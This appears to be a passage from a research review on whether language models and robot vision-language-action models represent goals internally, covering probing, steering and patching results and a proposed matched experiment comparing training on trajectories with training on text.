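*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model was given a text version of MiniGrid, the software Bloom used for gridworlds. It saw the whole map, with one token per square, and moved one step at a time towards a goal square that the prompt described.

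The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model evidently responded to the goal's location and had no strong preference for one side of the grid.

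The model could also handle a subgoal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Such moves were rare, since 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Roughly half of the possible moves on an open board bring an agent closer to any given square, so 75% is a clear but moderate bias. When two routes were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

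Arghal and colleagues suggest that the prompt's goal competes with an association between keys and progress in games that the model learned in training. The bias could reflect an objective of the model's own, but it could equally be a habit copied from descriptions of games, where people usually take the keys they see.

### Reading the map and the coming moves

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after the written reasoning. Each probe took an activation vector $h$ and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A two-layer probe was right about 70% of the time, peaking at 75.7% on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The two-layer probe usually found the agent and the goal but spread each over several neighbouring squares. Its best guess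 was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. It was worse at recovering walls.

Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The linear probe had little chance of finding a linear map, however. Its score for "goal" at the square $(x,y)$ has the form

$$w\cdot h+ax+by+c$$

so the difference between its scores for two squares depends only on their coordinates. The activations can raise or lower all the scores together, but they can't make the probe favour the left of one board and the right of another. A separate linear probe for each coordinate of the goal would be a fairer test.

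The two-layer probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, while the next move became easier to decode. A small transformer trained to predict ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. For runs of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning were more informative. The transformer predicted the first five moves correctly from them in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because an agent on an open board often repeats the same move, so a decoder using only the rough direction of the goal would easily beat it.

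On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map the researchers had decoded, which suggests that an inaccurate internal map caused some of the mistakes. But across all moves, the model's choices matched the real grid at least as well as the decoded one at almost every grid size and density, so the decoded map explains the model's behavior less completely than the map in its prompt does.

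The causal tests mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal in another place. Patching a single layer had no effect at the positions where their probes worked. The patch changed the model's choices only when it covered all layers, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the last token before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model another grid. The study therefore shows that the goal's position can be decoded, but it did not find an internal variable that redirects the agent the way the controllers for inferred subgoals did.

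GPT-OSS-20B didn't have to infer its goal, and it was trained on text and then with reinforcement learning. So its behaviour in the gridworld can't show what next-token prediction alone would have produced.

### What remains of a language model after robot training

Vision-language-action models begin as language models that can also process images, and then learn to control a robot by behaviour cloning. Comparing such a model before and after behaviour cloning shows how imitation affects representations learned from text.

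Häon and colleagues compared the MLP neurons of a robot model called π0 before and after robot training. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and converting that vector into token scores shows which tokens the neuron promotes. The share of neurons with a recognisable theme was about the same before and after training, and training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons to produce actions. Some neurons in every layer promoted tokens that stand for movements, most often in the last layer.

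Some of the surviving words can be used to control movement. In the robot model OpenVLA, activating neurons for "fast" moved the arm about 28% further than activating neurons for "slow". On a physical arm, "slow" and "low" had the expected effects, but "fast" and "high" hardly differed from no intervention, possibly because the arm already moved quickly and lifted objects high. Imitation had connected these words to actions even though nobody had labelled the recorded movements as slow or fast. However, the words describe how the arm moves rather than the goal of the movement.

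Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found features more closely related to a task. They classed a feature as general if it responded to the same kind of event in many recordings, and as memorised if it was tied to a particular recording or scene. In the language part of π0.5, a successor to π0, about 97% of features were memorised after training on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks. After training on DROID, a collection with 1,545 tasks, 89% were. The exact difference is uncertain because the features were sorted by a different classifier for each dataset, with the LIBERO classifier based on 30 hand-labelled features. The lower share for DROID agrees with the theory that varied surroundings discourage a network from storing routes.

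One general feature was active while the arm carried an object and grew stronger as it neared the destination. When Swann and colleagues boosted it throughout a task, the arm skipped the object and went straight to the plate or basket where the object belonged. The same feature worked for different destinations, so it can't encode a particular one. It seems to represent the stage of the task when the arm should go to the destination, while some other part of the network encodes where that is. Another feature made the arm hover above an object without grasping it.

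### Changing a robot's goal

A goal-like representation would have to change the destination or the object itself. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a linear probe both to read a variable and to steer it. If the probe's reading $\hat\xi=W^\top x+b$ is below a chosen minimum, their controller adds

$$u=(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

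to the activations, which is the smallest change that brings the reading up to the minimum. If the probe reads a height of 10 cm and the minimum is 15, the controller adds just enough to make it read 15, and above 15 it does nothing. In simulation and on a real arm, this kept π0.5 closer to the chosen limits while it continued to do its tasks.

According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, the method can also change which object π0.5 picks up. This is close to the test missing from the coloured-squares experiments, in which nobody steered along the direction the probe read. π0.5 differs in receiving its goal as an instruction.

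The same study's replay experiments found fixed movements in the part of π0.5 that drives the motors, but the choice of task appears to lie in the language part. When the researchers left the instruction blank, editing the activations at the instruction's position made the robot choose the right task again in four of the five models tested. Random edits and edits for other tasks did not. This is good causal evidence that those activations affect the choice of task. However, the edit amounts to giving the robot its instruction back, so it is little evidence of whether the model could work out a goal from behaviour.

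Models trained to control robots can also learn to ignore the instruction. When the instruction was blank, π0.5 still succeeded in 31.6% of episodes where the visible objects largely determined the task, but in only 5.8% where the scene allowed several tasks. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. If the scene predicts the demonstrator's goal, imitation training does little to make a network depend on the instruction, even if probes can still decode the instruction's words.

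There is less evidence that models represent future states. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict how the model's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1 to 30 steps. The model's internal activations predicted the change better than its input did. Molinari and colleagues consider this a sign of an internal world model, but the arm's movement probably causes much of the change, so a network that encoded only its next action could give the same result. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) draws a useful distinction between general features that react to the current state and those that predict a later one, and applies it both to robot models that generate future images and to those that output only actions.

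### Why the existing results are hard to compare

The experiments in these studies differ in too many ways besides the networks' training data to show that networks trained on trajectories have goals one can edit and that language models mostly don't.

| Confound | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Size | MemoryDT has three layers, while GPT-OSS-20B has about 20 billion parameters | Larger models may plan more, whatever their data |
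| Data variety | The coloured squares move in every run, while objects in robot datasets often stay in place | A network trained on fixed layouts can store a route |
| Given or inferred goals | GPT-OSS-20B reads its goal in the prompt, while the coloured-squares network must infer its subgoals | A probe may find only a trace of the input |
| Task length | A planned rhyme lasts one line, while a Minecraft tool takes minutes | Short tasks can't reveal a lasting goal |
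| Later reinforcement learning | GPT-OSS-20B and the Minecraft agent had it, while the coloured-squares network did not | A goal may come from the reward rather than from prediction |

GPT-OSS-20B and the coloured-squares transformer differ on all five. The tests also differed, because Kobayashi and colleagues trained a controller to redirect their network, while Arghal and colleagues copied activations without any training. A trained controller can search for an edit that works, so its success and the failure of simple patching don't show that one network has a more usable goal than the other.

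### A matched experiment

A researcher could remove most of these differences by recording every run twice. For example, agents trained by reinforcement learning might visit coloured squares in various orders, on boards where the squares and walls keep moving. One record would list the observations and actions as tokens. The other would describe the same run in plain sentences, such as "The agent is below the red square. It steps up." The researcher would generate these sentences from a fixed template, so that both records contained the same information and neither named the agent's goal.

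Identical transformers would then learn from each kind of record, starting from random weights and with several training runs per condition. Since behaviour clones and language models also differ in which predictions count towards the loss, the experiment needs four conditions:

| Record | Only actions count | Every token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | Ordinary behaviour cloning | Cloning plus prediction of observations |
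| Sentences | Prediction of only the words that name a move | GPT-2's objective |

The usual comparison is between a behaviour clone (top left) and GPT-2 (bottom right). Testing the other two conditions would show whether the format or the loss caused any difference between them.

The amount of data is harder to match, because sentences are longer and most of their tokens don't depend on the goal. The experiment would have to match the networks once by number of runs and once by number of tokens, because the network trained on sentences would process many more tokens in the first case and see fewer runs in the second.

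To test for a goal, the researcher would copy middle-layer activations from a run heading for red into one heading for blue, a swap missing from the coloured-squares experiments. Each network would then continue the run, either by choosing moves or by writing sentences that a program converts into moves. To test for a plan, the researcher could make a similar swap on boards with two gaps in a wall. The researcher would have to use the same edit, at the same relative depth, in every network.

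Further versions could restore the confounds one at a time, by naming the goal at the start, lengthening the course, enlarging the networks, or adding reinforcement learning. Mixing increasing amounts of ordinary web text with the sentences might be the most informative change. If the goal representation was present when the network trained on the sentences alone but weakened as web text was added, the likely reason would be competition for the network's capacity rather than anything about learning from language.

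No one appears to have published this experiment. Reid and colleagues came close to matching the networks with ChibiT, but they trained it on unrelated text and then on trajectories, and mainly compared scores. Takagi compared the internals of networks with the same architecture but didn't look for goals. Kobayashi and colleagues covered part of the top row by varying the weight given to predicting observations. The bottom row, where a network learns about the same agents from sentences, seems untested.
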